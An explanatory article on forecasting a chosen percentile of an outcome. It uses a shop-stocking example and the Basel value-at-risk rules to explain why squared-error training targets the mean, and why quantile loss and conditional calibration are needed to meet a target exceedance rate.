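# Quantile regression and squared-error training for forecasts with a target exceedance rate

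## What it means for a forecast to meet a target exceedance rate

Quantile regression is a statistical method for predicting a chosen percentile of an outcome from information available beforehand. The economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced it in 1978. It suits problems in which the outcome should exceed the forecast in only a fixed share of cases, such as setting a stock level that demand should exceed on one day in ten. Most predictive models are instead trained by minimizing the squared gap between forecast and outcome. This method estimates the average outcome, so a forecaster who uses it to set a stock level has to add a margin afterwards.

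Both approaches are judged by the exceedance rate, which is the share of cases in which the outcome is higher than the forecast. Coverage is the share in which the outcome is at or below the forecast, so the two add up to one. The level, written τ (tau), is the coverage the forecaster wants, so the target exceedance rate is 1 − τ. For example, a level of 0.9 means a target exceedance rate of 10%.

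### Distributions, means and quantiles

The distribution of an outcome Y describes how likely its possible values are. It is most conveniently written as the function F(r) = Pr(Y ≤ r), the probability that Y is at most r. The distribution depends on what the forecaster knows. For example, tomorrow's demand for ice cream has one distribution for someone who knows nothing about tomorrow and another for someone who has seen the weather forecast. The second is a conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of Y given the inputs X, where X is whatever the forecaster knows when making the forecast.

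A single-number forecast has to summarize this distribution. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The median splits the distribution into two equally likely halves, and quantiles extend the median to other splits. *Quantile methods* (Arellano, 2009) defines the τth quantile as the lowest value r for which F(r) is at least τ, so the quantile at τ = 0.9 is the 90th percentile. A conditional quantile applies the same definition to the conditional distribution. A forecast with a target exceedance rate of 1 − τ should equal the conditional quantile at level τ.

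The words "at least" in the definition matter when outcomes come in whole units. In Arellano's example, an outcome takes each of the values 1 to 5 with probability 0.2. At τ = 0.75 the quantile is 4, because F(3) is 0.6 and F(4) is 0.8. The outcome exceeds this correct forecast 20% of the time, not the target 25%. For products that sell a handful of units a day, an exceedance rate somewhat below target is therefore not necessarily an error. For quantities that vary continuously, a correct forecast's exceedance rate equals the target.

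People who ask for "a forecast" often don't say which summary of the distribution they want. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that such a request is incomplete unless it specifies a feature of the distribution or the error measure used to evaluate the forecast. Otherwise one forecaster may report the mean and another the median, and both may be right. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset value, the median on any given day is 0.455 times the mean, and the value exceeds its mean on only about 32% of days. A target exceedance rate removes the ambiguity because it specifies which quantile to forecast.

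### Where such targets arise

Retailers set such targets when they decide how much to stock. *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (Winkelmann, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) describes online grocers that aim for service levels of 97% to 99%, because a customer who finds one item missing may abandon the whole basket. Targets for a shop shelf can be lower. *Intraday Retail Sales Forecast* (2019) leaves the level to the store manager and uses 90% in its replenishment example. A retailer can choose τ directly, as in these examples, or derive it from the costs of shortage and surplus.

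"Service level" has two meanings in inventory management. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) distinguishes the Type 1 service level, which is the probability that demand does not exceed stock, from the Type 2 level, which measures the fill rate (the share of demand that the stock satisfies). Only Type 1 is coverage in the sense above, because the fill rate also depends on how large the shortages are.

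Electricity grids need spare capacity for when generation and consumption differ. A 2017 European Commission regulation (published on EUR-Lex) requires grid operators to hold enough reserve to cover imbalances in each direction at least 99% of the time, based on historical records.

Banks forecast a limit on their trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, requires a bank's model to produce a daily value-at-risk figure at the 99th percentile. A day when the loss exceeds that figure counts as an exception, and supervisors respond to the number of exceptions over 250 trading days. The outcome here is the size of the loss and the target exceedance rate is 1%, so a bank with an accurate model should expect two or three exceptions in that period.

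### A running example

Suppose a shop stocks one product and knows each evening whether the next day will be quiet or busy. Half of the days are quiet and half are busy. Demand is normally distributed, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 on quiet days, and mean 200 and standard deviation 60 on busy days. The shop wants demand to exceed its stock on 10% of days, so τ = 0.9.

For a normal distribution, as Arellano shows, the quantile is the mean plus the standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the τth quantile of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At τ = 0.9 this multiplier is 1.2816. The right forecasts are therefore

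- 100 + 1.2816 × 10 = 112.8 on quiet days, and
- 200 + 1.2816 × 60 = 276.9 on busy days.

The margin above the mean is about 13 units on a quiet day and 77 on a busy one. Demand on busy days is twice as high on average but six times as spread out, and the margin scales with the spread. Data whose spread changes with the inputs are called heteroscedastic.

With these stocks, the shop runs out on 10% of days but turns away few customers. Expected unmet demand is about 1.7 units a day against mean demand of 150, so the shop meets 98.9% of demand (its fill rate). A manager who took "90% service level" to mean a 90% fill rate would order far less.

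Suppose the shop did not know what kind of day was coming. It would face a mixture of the two distributions, with a mean of 150 and a median of about 114, because the busy days stretch the upper end. The 90th percentile of the mixture is 250.5. Demand almost never exceeds that level on a quiet day and exceeds it 20% of the time on a busy day, which averages to 10%.

### Marginal and conditional calibration

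A shop that knows the kind of day could still meet its target by stocking 250.5 every day, but that amount would be wrong for both kinds of day.

| | Quiet days | Busy days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional quantile | 112.8 | 276.9 | 194.9 (average) |
| Exceedance rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Constant forecast | 250.5 | 250.5 | 250.5 |
| Exceedance rate | about 0% | 20% | 10% |

A forecast is marginally calibrated if it meets the target rate over all cases together, and conditionally calibrated if it meets that rate for each kind of case, as defined by the inputs. Both rows of forecasts in the table are marginally calibrated, but only the first is conditionally calibrated. The constant forecast leaves the shop short on busy days twice as often as intended, overstocks it on quiet days, and ties up 56 more units on average.

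Conditional calibration implies marginal calibration, because a rate of 10% in every group averages to 10%. The reverse does not hold, because a shop could order nothing on every tenth day and far more than it could sell on the other nine, and demand would exceed its stock on almost exactly 10% of days. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020), which calls the marginal property average calibration and the conditional one individual calibration, makes the same point about forecasts that only reproduce the overall quantiles. These forecasts pass the average check but are of little use because they ignore the inputs.

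In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the effect of a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, if they were right for enough of the older patients.

Errors that are predictable from context can cancel in the total, an observation that Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) credit to the econometrician Peter Christoffersen (1998). Their paper, *Bet on Features*, reports an example in quantile forecasts of sales at Rossmann drugstores, produced by Chronos-2, a widely used general-purpose time-series model. Checks based only on the overall record of hits and misses rarely detected a problem at the central quantile levels, but checks that also took account of promotions, or of whether the day was a Saturday, detected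 miscalibration.

Their paper also makes explicit that conditional calibration is always relative to somebody's information. A forecast that is calibrated given a set of inputs is also calibrated given any subset of them, but a checker with fewer inputs may be unable to detect a fault. Their example is a wholesaler who reviews a retailer's demand forecasts without access to the retailer's promotion calendar. In the running example, a reviewer who sees sales and stock but does not know which days were busy has no grounds for objecting to 250.5.

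"Conditional" has a second use in the literature. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, condition on the forecast itself. They ask, for example, whether the outcomes in all cases with a forecast of 250 behave as that forecast implies. The constant forecast passes this test because all cases share the same forecast, so the test reduces to the marginal one. Below, conditional calibration always means calibration given the inputs.

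If there are only two kinds of day and both occur often, a forecaster can check conditional calibration by counting how often outcomes exceed the forecast on each kind. But real inputs often include temperatures, prices and past sales, and hardly any combination of these occurs twice. Barber and colleagues review proofs that no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every value of continuous inputs, for every possible distribution, unless its prediction intervals have infinite expected length. A forecaster who wants more than the marginal rate must therefore assume something about the data, usually that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, or settle for checking a limited number of groups.

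The official targets above are marginal. The electricity regulation refers to the share of time over a historical record, and the Basel rule counts a bank's exceptions over the whole year. A bank could therefore pass even if all its exceptions fell in turbulent weeks, when the limit matters most.

### How noisy an observed rate is

An observed exceedance rate is an estimate from a finite number of cases, and it varies by chance even when the forecasts are exactly right. Each case contributes a 1 if the outcome exceeds the forecast and a 0 if it does not. When the true exceedance rate is 1 − τ, this 0-or-1 variable has variance τ(1 − τ), so the average over n independent cases has a standard error of

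√(τ(1 − τ)/n).

For τ = 0.9 and n = 250, roughly a year of working days, the standard error is √(0.09/250) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. About 95% of observed rates fall within two standard errors of the target, between 6.2% and 13.8%. The shop should therefore expect 25 exceedances, but anything from 16 to 34 would be unremarkable. A year of data cannot distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 12%. Halving the standard error takes four years of data, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

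At higher levels, the standard error is larger relative to the target exceedance rate. At τ = 0.99 with 250 cases, it is 0.63 percentage points, more than half of the 1% target. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that an accurate bank model produces five or more exceptions in 10.8% of such samples. A model with true coverage of 98%, twice the intended exceedance rate, produces fewer than five in 43.9% of them. No single cut-off keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the Committee sorts results into three zones: green up to four exceptions, amber from five to nine, and red from ten.

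Splitting the record by kind of case makes each exceedance rate less precise but can reveal much larger errors than the overall rate shows. For the shop's 125 busy days, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points around a 10% target. Under the constant forecast, the busy-day rate would be near 20%, almost four standard errors too high, while the overall rate would look close to the target. If the shop instead used fifty groups of five days each, the standard error in each group would be 13 points, too large for the rates to be of much use.

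All these figures assume independent cases, but daily data are often dependent. A heat wave that raises demand for a week can produce seven exceedances in a row that carry little more information than one. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives, and 250 days may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

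## Why squared error yields the mean and absolute error the median

Training a model means choosing parameters that minimize its average error on past data. The loss function is the formula for the error in a single case, and it determines which summary of the outcome's distribution the model predicts. Squared error yields the mean and absolute error the median, but the shop in the running example needs the 90th percentile.

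### Forecasting with a single number

Suppose a forecaster has no inputs and must give the same number z every time. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − z)²] = E[Y²] − 2zE[Y] + z².

The derivative of the expected squared error, E[(Y − z)²], with respect to z is 2z − 2E[Y], which is zero when z equals the mean, E[Y]. The second derivative is 2, so this point is the only minimum.

The expected absolute error, E|Y − z|, takes a little more care because |Y − z| has a corner at z = Y. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, splits it into the outcomes below z and those above. Raising z slightly increases the error for every outcome at or below z, which has probability F(z), and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above z, which has probability 1 − F(z). The derivative is therefore

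F(z) − (1 − F(z)) = 2F(z) − 1,

which is zero when F(z) = ½. That point is the median.

Under squared error, an outcome's influence on the best forecast grows with its distance from the forecast, while under absolute error only the number of outcomes on each side of the forecast matters. For example, sales of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 over five days have a mean of 7 and a median of 4. The squared errors add up to 220 for a forecast of 7 and 265 for a forecast of 4, so the mean is the better forecast. The absolute errors add up to 26 for a forecast of 7 and 21 for a forecast of 4, so the median is better. If the last day's sales had been 40, the mean would have been 11 and the median would still have been 4.

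### Forecasting with inputs

A model with inputs produces a forecast m(x) for each input value x. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, extend the argument by writing the expected loss L in two steps:

E[L(m(X), Y)] = E[ E[L(m(X), Y) | X] ].

The inner expectation is the average loss among cases with the same inputs. If the model can take any value at each x, it minimizes the overall expected loss by minimizing the inner expectation separately for each x. This is the single-number problem again, with the conditional distribution in place of the overall one, so squared error yields the conditional mean and absolute error yields the conditional median.

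In the running example, a model that takes the kind of day as an input predicts 100 on quiet days and 200 on busy days under either loss, because a normal distribution has the same mean and median. A model without that input predicts 150 under squared error and about 114 under absolute error.

These statements describe an ideal model. Fissler and colleagues divide the excess loss of a real one into approximation error (no model of the chosen type matches the ideal), estimation error (the sample is finite) and optimization error (the fitting procedure stops short of the minimum). For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship will be too high for some inputs and too low for others, however much data there is. When data are scarce, a very flexible model fits chance variation in the sample. Many procedures limit this by penalizing complexity, which deliberately moves the predictions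 away from the sample averages. The penalty must shrink as the sample grows for the model to approach the true conditional mean.

The mean must also exist, as *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) states. Some distributions have tails so heavy that their mean is infinite or undefined, though a median always exists. Gneiting adds that if the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, every forecast has infinite expected squared error, so that expected error cannot be used to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

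Transforming the outcome before training changes the target. Fissler and colleagues fitted a least-squares model to the logarithm of insurance claim costs, converted its predictions back to money, and then had to multiply them by 6.64 to correct the bias. Squared error on the log scale targets the mean of the logarithm. If costs are log-normal (their logarithm is normally distributed), converting that mean back gives the median cost, which is far below the mean for costs as skewed as these.

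### How often outcomes exceed the mean

The mean balances the distances to outcomes above and below it, so its exceedance rate depends on the shape of the distribution. For an exponential outcome, a common model for waiting times, the probability of exceeding r is exp(−r/mean), which is 1/e, or 36.8%, when r equals the mean. For a log-normal outcome whose logarithm has standard deviation σ, the mean lies σ/2 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so the exceedance rate is 1 − Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

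| Distribution of the outcome | Mean ÷ median | Exceedance rate of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 (if the mean is not zero) | 50% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 1.13 | 40.1% |
| Exponential | 1.44 | 36.8% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 1.65 | 30.9% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 7.39 | 15.9% |

All the skewed distributions in the table have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. A long lower tail pulls the mean below the median, so the outcome exceeds its mean more than half the time. For example, an outcome equal to a fixed maximum minus an exponentially distributed shortfall exceeds its mean 63.2% of the time.

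An outcome can exceed its mean at any rate between 0 and 100%. If a product sells one unit on a fraction p of days and nothing on the others, its mean demand is p, and demand exceeds that mean on a fraction p of days. A mean forecast can therefore meet a 10% target, but only by coincidence. A log-normal outcome exceeds its mean 10% of the time only when σ = 2.56, where the mean is 27 times the median.

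Real data can be very skewed without reaching that point. In the insurance data that Fissler and colleagues used for training, the mean claim was 13,001. This is 28 times the 40th percentile (461) but below the 90th percentile (18,558), so more than 10% of claims exceed the mean.

The exceedance rate also depends on what the forecaster knows. In the running example, demand exceeds the conditional mean on 50% of days. A shop that cannot tell quiet days from busy ones would stock 150, and demand would exceed that on 40% of days. Knowing which days are busy improves the mean forecast but moves its exceedance rate further from the 10% target.

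The median's exceedance rate is more predictable than the mean's. Any continuous outcome exceeds its median 50% of the time, whatever the shape of its distribution, but that is five times the shop's target. The rate can be lower for outcomes in whole units. For example, a product that sells one unit on one day in twenty has a median demand of zero, so a model trained on absolute error would set its stock at zero.

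### Consistent losses

Gneiting argues that a request for a forecast must specify either a loss or a feature of the distribution. When it specifies a feature, the loss used to judge the forecasts should be consistent for that feature.

A loss S(x, y), for a forecast x and an outcome y, is consistent for a feature T if reporting T always gives the lowest expected loss:

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every forecast x and every distribution F under consideration.

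A loss function is consistent for a statistic, such as the mean, if forecasting that statistic minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

Very poor forecasts can score better than good ones when the loss doesn't match the feature of the distribution being forecast. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, a "statistician" knows the process and reports the true conditional mean each day, while a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. The pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician reports the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster who also knows the process but reports the median achieves 0.86.

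*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the same kind of reversal with simulated product lifetimes. Two forecasters know everything about each product except a remaining lifetime, which is exponential with a mean of one month. One knows this distribution, and the other wrongly believes that the mean is half a month. When both report means, the mistaken forecaster has the lower absolute error, 0.706 against 0.729, because the true median of the remaining lifetime, 0.69 months, is closer to the wrong mean of 0.5 than to the right mean of 1. On the same forecasts, the better-informed forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.987 against 1.229. The better-informed forecaster also has the lower absolute error when both report medians.

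Absolute percentage error, |(x − y)/y|, matters more because businesses use it widely. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. The forecast that minimizes its expected value is the median of a reweighted distribution that gives extra weight to small outcomes, so it tends to reward severe under-forecasting. For a log-normal outcome with σ = 1, the best forecast under this loss is 37% of the median, and the outcome exceeds that forecast 84% of the time.

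#### Which losses target the mean

Squared error is one member of a large family. Building on a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage, Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly the Bregman functions. Each is built from a convex function φ and measures the gap, at the outcome y, between φ and its tangent line at the forecast x:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − [φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x)].

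Here φ′ is the slope of φ, and φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For a smooth φ, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to x is φ″(x)(x − E[Y]), so the mean minimizes the expected loss whichever φ is used.

The family includes losses that treat errors in the two directions very differently. One is QLIKE, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes as a regular choice for evaluating forecasts of financial variance. For an outcome y and a forecast x, it equals y/x − log(y/x) − 1. When the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.307 and a forecast of 1.5 has a loss of 0.072, so the loss for the under-forecast is more than four times that for an equally large over-forecast. The best forecast under QLIKE is still the mean, so penalizing under-forecasts more heavily is not enough to produce a high percentile. Switching from squared error to the Poisson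 or gamma losses that insurers use for skewed data is not enough either, because these are also Bregman functions.

#### Which losses target a quantile

Quantiles have their own family, which Gneiting calls generalized piecewise linear functions:

S(x, y) = (1(x ≥ y) − τ)(g(x) − g(y)).

Here 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is an increasing function. For a continuous outcome and a smooth g, the derivative of the expected loss is g′(x)(F(x) − τ), which is zero where F(x) = τ. This condition depends only on the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast, which a target exceedance rate specifies. Choosing g(x) = x gives the quantile loss, which at τ = 0.5 is half the absolute error.

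### What goes wrong when RMSE ranks high percentiles

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. Taking the root returns the figure to the units of the outcome without changing the ranking of models, so RMSE rewards the same forecasts as squared error. The expected squared error of any forecast m(X) is

E[(m(X) − E[Y|X])²] + E[Var(Y|X)].

The right-hand term is the variance that remains when the inputs are known, and no forecast can reduce it. The other term is the average squared distance between the forecast and the conditional mean. A 90th-percentile forecast should lie well above the mean, but RMSE counts that whole margin as error.

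For the shop, the effect looks like this:

| Stock on quiet / busy days | Exceedance rate | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 200 (conditional means) | 50% | 43.0 |
| 106.4 / 238.4 (half the correct margin) | 26% | 51.1 |
| 150 / 150 (overall mean) | 40% | 66.0 |
| 112.8 / 276.9 (conditional 90th percentiles) | 10% | 69.9 |

The only forecast that meets the target ranks last, below even a constant forecast of 150. That constant is the same for every kind of day and leaves the shop short four times as often as intended.

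The same bias affects model selection. If a forecaster trains several models for the 90th percentile and keeps the one with the lowest RMSE on fresh data, models that forecast too low have an advantage. Outcomes are then likely to exceed the chosen model's forecasts too often, even if every model was trained with the right loss. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) makes the general point that a better score can come from shifting forecasts towards whatever the score rewards, without any better information. It shows that SEEPS, a popular score for rainfall forecasts, can favor much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the predicted distributions are identical.

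RMSE can still rank two percentile forecasts correctly. In the running example, the conditional percentiles are the better forecast, and their RMSE is 69.9, compared with 120 for the constant 250.5. Their RMSE is lower because knowing the kind of day lets the shop stay closer to the mean on quiet days. RMSE contains no term for the exceedance rate, so it may rank another pair of forecasts incorrectly.

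### Is squared error a neutral measure of accuracy?

RMSE is widely used, and many forecasters would defend it as the standard measure of accuracy, whatever the forecast is for. Gneiting found that 58 of the 63 papers that reported average forecast errors in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) still lists RMSE and mean absolute error as the two most popular measures for single-number forecasts. Squared error can also look impartial because it treats over- and under-forecasts alike.

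But treating the two kinds of error equally assumes that ten units of unsold stock are exactly as bad as ten units of unmet demand, and a shop that wants to run out on only 10% of days has already rejected that assumption. The usual statistical justification for squared error also depends on how the noise is distributed. Berzal shows that minimizing squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation (choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable) if the noise is normal with constant variance. Absolute error has the same justification if the noise follows a Laplace distribution. The shop's demand is six times as spread out on busy days as on quiet ones, so the constant-variance condition fails. Squared error still targets the mean, but there is no special reason to treat it as the natural measure.

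Squared error is one of many Bregman functions that can be used to score forecasts of the mean. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, point out that the choice of function can change the ranking of imperfect forecasts. They propose plotting the scores of competing forecasts across the full range of elementary losses, from which every consistent loss can be built. If one forecast has the lower score throughout, it also has the lower score under every consistent loss. Fissler and colleagues drew such plots for their insurance models. Gradient-boosted trees did best over a large range of losses, while a Poisson regression did well under some and poorly under others.

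Gneiting quotes the economists Bowsher and Meeks (2008), who cited a study of interest rates by Leitch and Tanner and wrote that squared error need not track the profit from acting on a forecast. Gneiting attributes this to poorly matched evaluation methods. In a 2012 lecture, he reported a student's attempt to replicate and extend the Leitch and Tanner study. The correlation between squared error and profit ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 across four trading rules, which is substantial but too weak for one to substitute for the other.

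*Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* notes that squared and absolute error lead to the same best forecast when the predicted distribution is symmetric. The choice between them therefore makes little difference to someone who wants the center of a roughly symmetric distribution, but neither loss is suitable for forecasting its 90th percentile.

### When the mean is the right target

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but quantiles lack this property. Suppose the shop has to budget for a year of 125 quiet days and 125 busy ones. Adding the daily means gives the correct expected demand, 37,500 units. Adding the daily 90th percentiles gives about 48,700. If demand is independent from day to day, the 90th percentile of the annual total is only about 38,400, because high and low days largely offset each other. A purchasing budget based on the summed percentiles would be 27%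 too large.

Insurers rely on the same property. Fissler and colleagues target the conditional mean because it helps price individual policies, and because averaging it over a portfolio estimates the portfolio's expected cost. Their costs are so skewed that premiums based on the median claim would fall far short of the total cost.

The mean is also the best decision when the actual loss is symmetric and quadratic, so that errors of the same size in either direction are equally bad and doubling an error quadruples the loss. Minimizing squared error then minimizes the actual loss.

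When the costs are known and take another form, Fissler and colleagues recommend using them directly as the loss. Their example is a windmill owner who sells electricity in advance and pays for supplying too much or too little. If each missing unit has one fixed cost and each surplus unit another, the best quantity to promise is a quantile of output, and the ratio of the two costs determines its level.

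## Why scaling up a mean forecast misses a high percentile

Many forecasters who need a high percentile already have a model that predicts the mean. They can raise its forecasts by multiplying them by a constant, adding a fixed margin, or adding some number of standard deviations. Each method gives the correct percentile if outcomes vary around the mean in a particular way. Otherwise, the forecaster can usually still find an adjustment that meets the target exceedance rate overall, but the rate will be too high for some kinds of case and too low for others.

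### Multiplying the mean

Inventory planners often express stock as a number of days of forecast demand. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) describes a consumer-goods company that calculates safety stock (the stock held above the forecast) from the size of past forecast errors, then converts it into a fixed number of days of forecast demand. When the forecast for a product doubles, so does its safety stock, which amounts to multiplying the mean forecast by a constant.

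This works if the outcome is the mean times noise that is independent of the inputs:

Y = μ(X) · ε.

Here μ(X) is the conditional mean, which must be positive, and ε is noise with a mean of 1. The conditional quantile is then μ(x) times the τth quantile of ε, so the same multiplier is right for every input. The condition is also necessary for the method to work at every level. The method works at a single level as long as the ratio of that percentile to the mean is the same for all inputs.

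Multiplicative noise makes the standard deviation proportional to the mean. In the running example, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean on quiet days and 30% on busy days, so it is not proportional. The correct multipliers are 1.128 on quiet days and 1.384 on busy days. If the standard deviation on busy days had been 20 instead of 60, a multiplier of 1.128 would have been correct for both kinds of day.

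A shop that wants a single multiplier can divide each past day's demand by its mean forecast and take the 90th percentile of these ratios. With enough data the result is 1.258, which gives a stock of 125.8 on quiet days and 251.6 on busy ones. Demand exceeds the stock on 0.5% of quiet days and 19.5% of busy days, or 10% of all days. The average stock is 188.7 units, slightly less than the 194.9 given by the correct percentiles, but expected unmet demand almost doubles, from 1.7 to 3.2 units a day, because the shop holds too little stock on busy days, when demand varies most.

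Sales counts often break the condition too. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent purchases, its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. When mean demand is 4, the 90th percentile is 7, or 1.75 times the mean. When mean demand is 100, the 90th percentile is 113, or 1.13 times the mean. Using the same multiplier for both products would understock the slow seller or overstock the fast one.

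### Adding a fixed margin

A fixed margin works if the outcome is the mean plus noise that is independent of the inputs:

Y = μ(X) + ε.

The conditional quantile is then μ(x) plus the τth quantile of ε. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, calls this the location-shift model, because a change in the inputs shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. If μ(x) is linear, the lines for the mean and the 90th percentile are parallel.

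The shop can set its margin to the 90th percentile of past residuals (demand minus the mean forecast), which is about 50.5. It would then stock 150.5 on quiet days, when demand almost never exceeds stock, and 250.5 on busy days, when demand exceeds stock 20% of the time.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, give a similar example with two groups whose noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. They put the same margin above and below every prediction, sized so that 80% of all outcomes fell inside. The ranges contained every outcome in the low-noise group but only 60% of those in the high-noise group.

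Constant spread appears to be uncommon in demand data. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kanet and colleagues that detected changing variance in more than 80% of the industries studied. *Time-Phased Safety Stocks Planning and its Financial Impacts*, an analysis of European industrial orders from 1985 onwards, also found that forecast errors for manufactured products were highly heteroscedastic. It argues that a single safety stock for the whole planning period may be insufficient. Multiplying the mean assumes one particular pattern of changing spread, so it is not a general solution either. In the data of Fernández-Palacios and colleagues, the relationship between forecast size and error variance differed from product to product.

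### When the mix of cases changes

With either method, the shop meets its 10% target only because quiet days offset busy ones. If busy days make up a share p of the total, the overall exceedance rate is

p × (rate on busy days) + (1 − p) × (rate on quiet days).

This average does not depend on p if the two rates are equal, as they are for the conditional quantiles. For the other forecasts it does. Suppose a holiday season raises the share of busy days from 50% to 80%:

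| Forecast | Stock on quiet / busy days | Exceedance rate on quiet / busy days | Overall, half of days busy | Overall, 80% of days busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.258 × mean | 125.8 / 251.6 | 0.5% / 19.5% | 10% | 15.7% |
| Mean + 50.5 | 150.5 / 250.5 | about 0% / 20% | 10% | 16.0% |
| Conditional 90th percentile | 112.8 / 276.9 | 10% / 10% | 10% | 10% |

The multiplier fails because the shop tuned it to a different mix of days. The distribution of demand on each kind of day has not changed, and the mean forecasts are still exactly right. In a slow season with only 20% busy days, demand would exceed the stock too rarely, on 4.3% of days.

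The shop could raise the multiplier to about 1.345 for the holiday season, but it would need time to notice the problem. Over 60 days it would expect about nine exceedances instead of six, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. If the season lasts two or three months, it may end before the problem is clear from the overall record. The shop could have found the fault before the season began by counting exceedances on busy days separately.

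### Adding standard deviations

A more flexible method lets the margin grow and shrink with the spread of the outcome. It works if

Y = μ(X) + σ(X) · ε,

where σ(X) is the conditional standard deviation and ε is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is independent of the inputs. This is called a location-scale model. As Arellano shows, its conditional quantile is μ(x) + σ(x) · G⁻¹(τ), where G⁻¹(τ) is the τth quantile of ε. The fixed margin is the special case in which σ(x) is constant, and the multiplier is the case in which σ(x) is proportional to μ(x).

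The forecaster therefore needs a correct model of the spread and the right number of standard deviations to add. The textbook formula takes this number, z, from the normal distribution, which gives 1.28 at τ = 0.9 and 2.33 at τ = 0.99. The formula is still in regular use. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts for products that sell only occasionally, uses it to convert every forecast into a stock level. The benchmark applies the same z to all forecasting methods so that differences in service come only from the forecasts.

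The textbook formula gives the shop the correct stocks if it uses a separate standard deviation for each kind of day. If the shop instead calculates one standard deviation from all its residuals, it gets 43.0, and the margin at τ = 0.9 is 55.1. Demand then exceeds the stock on 9.0% of days, close to the 10% target. At τ = 0.99, however, the same calculation gives an exceedance rate of 2.4% instead of 1%. Although demand is normal on each kind of day, the pooled residuals are a mixture of two normal distributions, which has heavier tails than a single normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

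#### When the noise is not normal

The normal formula can also fail when the standard deviation is exactly right. An exponential outcome with a mean of 1 also has a standard deviation of 1, so the formula gives 1 + z. The outcome exceeds that value with probability exp(−(1 + z)).

| Level τ | Normal formula | True percentile | Target exceedance rate | Actual exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
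| 0.80 | 1.84 | 1.61 | 20% | 15.9% |
| 0.90 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 10% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 5% | 7.1% |
| 0.99 | 3.33 | 4.61 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 0.999 | 4.09 | 6.91 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The formula is too high at moderate levels, almost exact at 0.9, and far too low at extreme levels, so a forecaster who checked it only at 0.9 would miss the error at 0.99. Multiplying the mean by a constant would give the exact percentile here, even across exponential outcomes with different means. An exponential outcome is its mean times noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the mean, so its 99th percentile is always 4.61 times its mean.

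Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018), in *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models*, found the same reversal in simulations. When demand followed a highly skewed gamma distribution, margins based on the normal formula gave too much coverage at targets of 85% and 90% and too little at 95% and 99%. They also forecast one week of demand for 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer, and a statistical test rejected normal errors for 88% of them.

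How far wrong can the number of standard deviations be? A standard result called Cantelli's inequality implies that, whatever the distribution, the τth quantile lies between

μ − σ√((1 − τ)/τ) and μ + σ√(τ/(1 − τ)).

A distribution's 90th percentile (τ = 0.9) can lie anywhere from one third of a standard deviation below the mean to three standard deviations above it. At τ = 0.99, the upper limit is almost ten standard deviations above the mean. The mean and standard deviation are therefore not enough to estimate a high percentile accurately without some knowledge of the distribution's shape.

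An ordinary slow-selling product can reach the lower limit. Suppose an item sells two units on 10% of days and none on the others. Its mean demand is 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.6, and its 90th percentile is 0, because demand is zero on exactly 90% of days. The percentile is below the mean, so adding any positive margin to the mean moves the forecast in the wrong direction. The normal formula gives 0.97. Rounding that to one unit would not prevent any stockouts, because demand is two units on every day the item sells.

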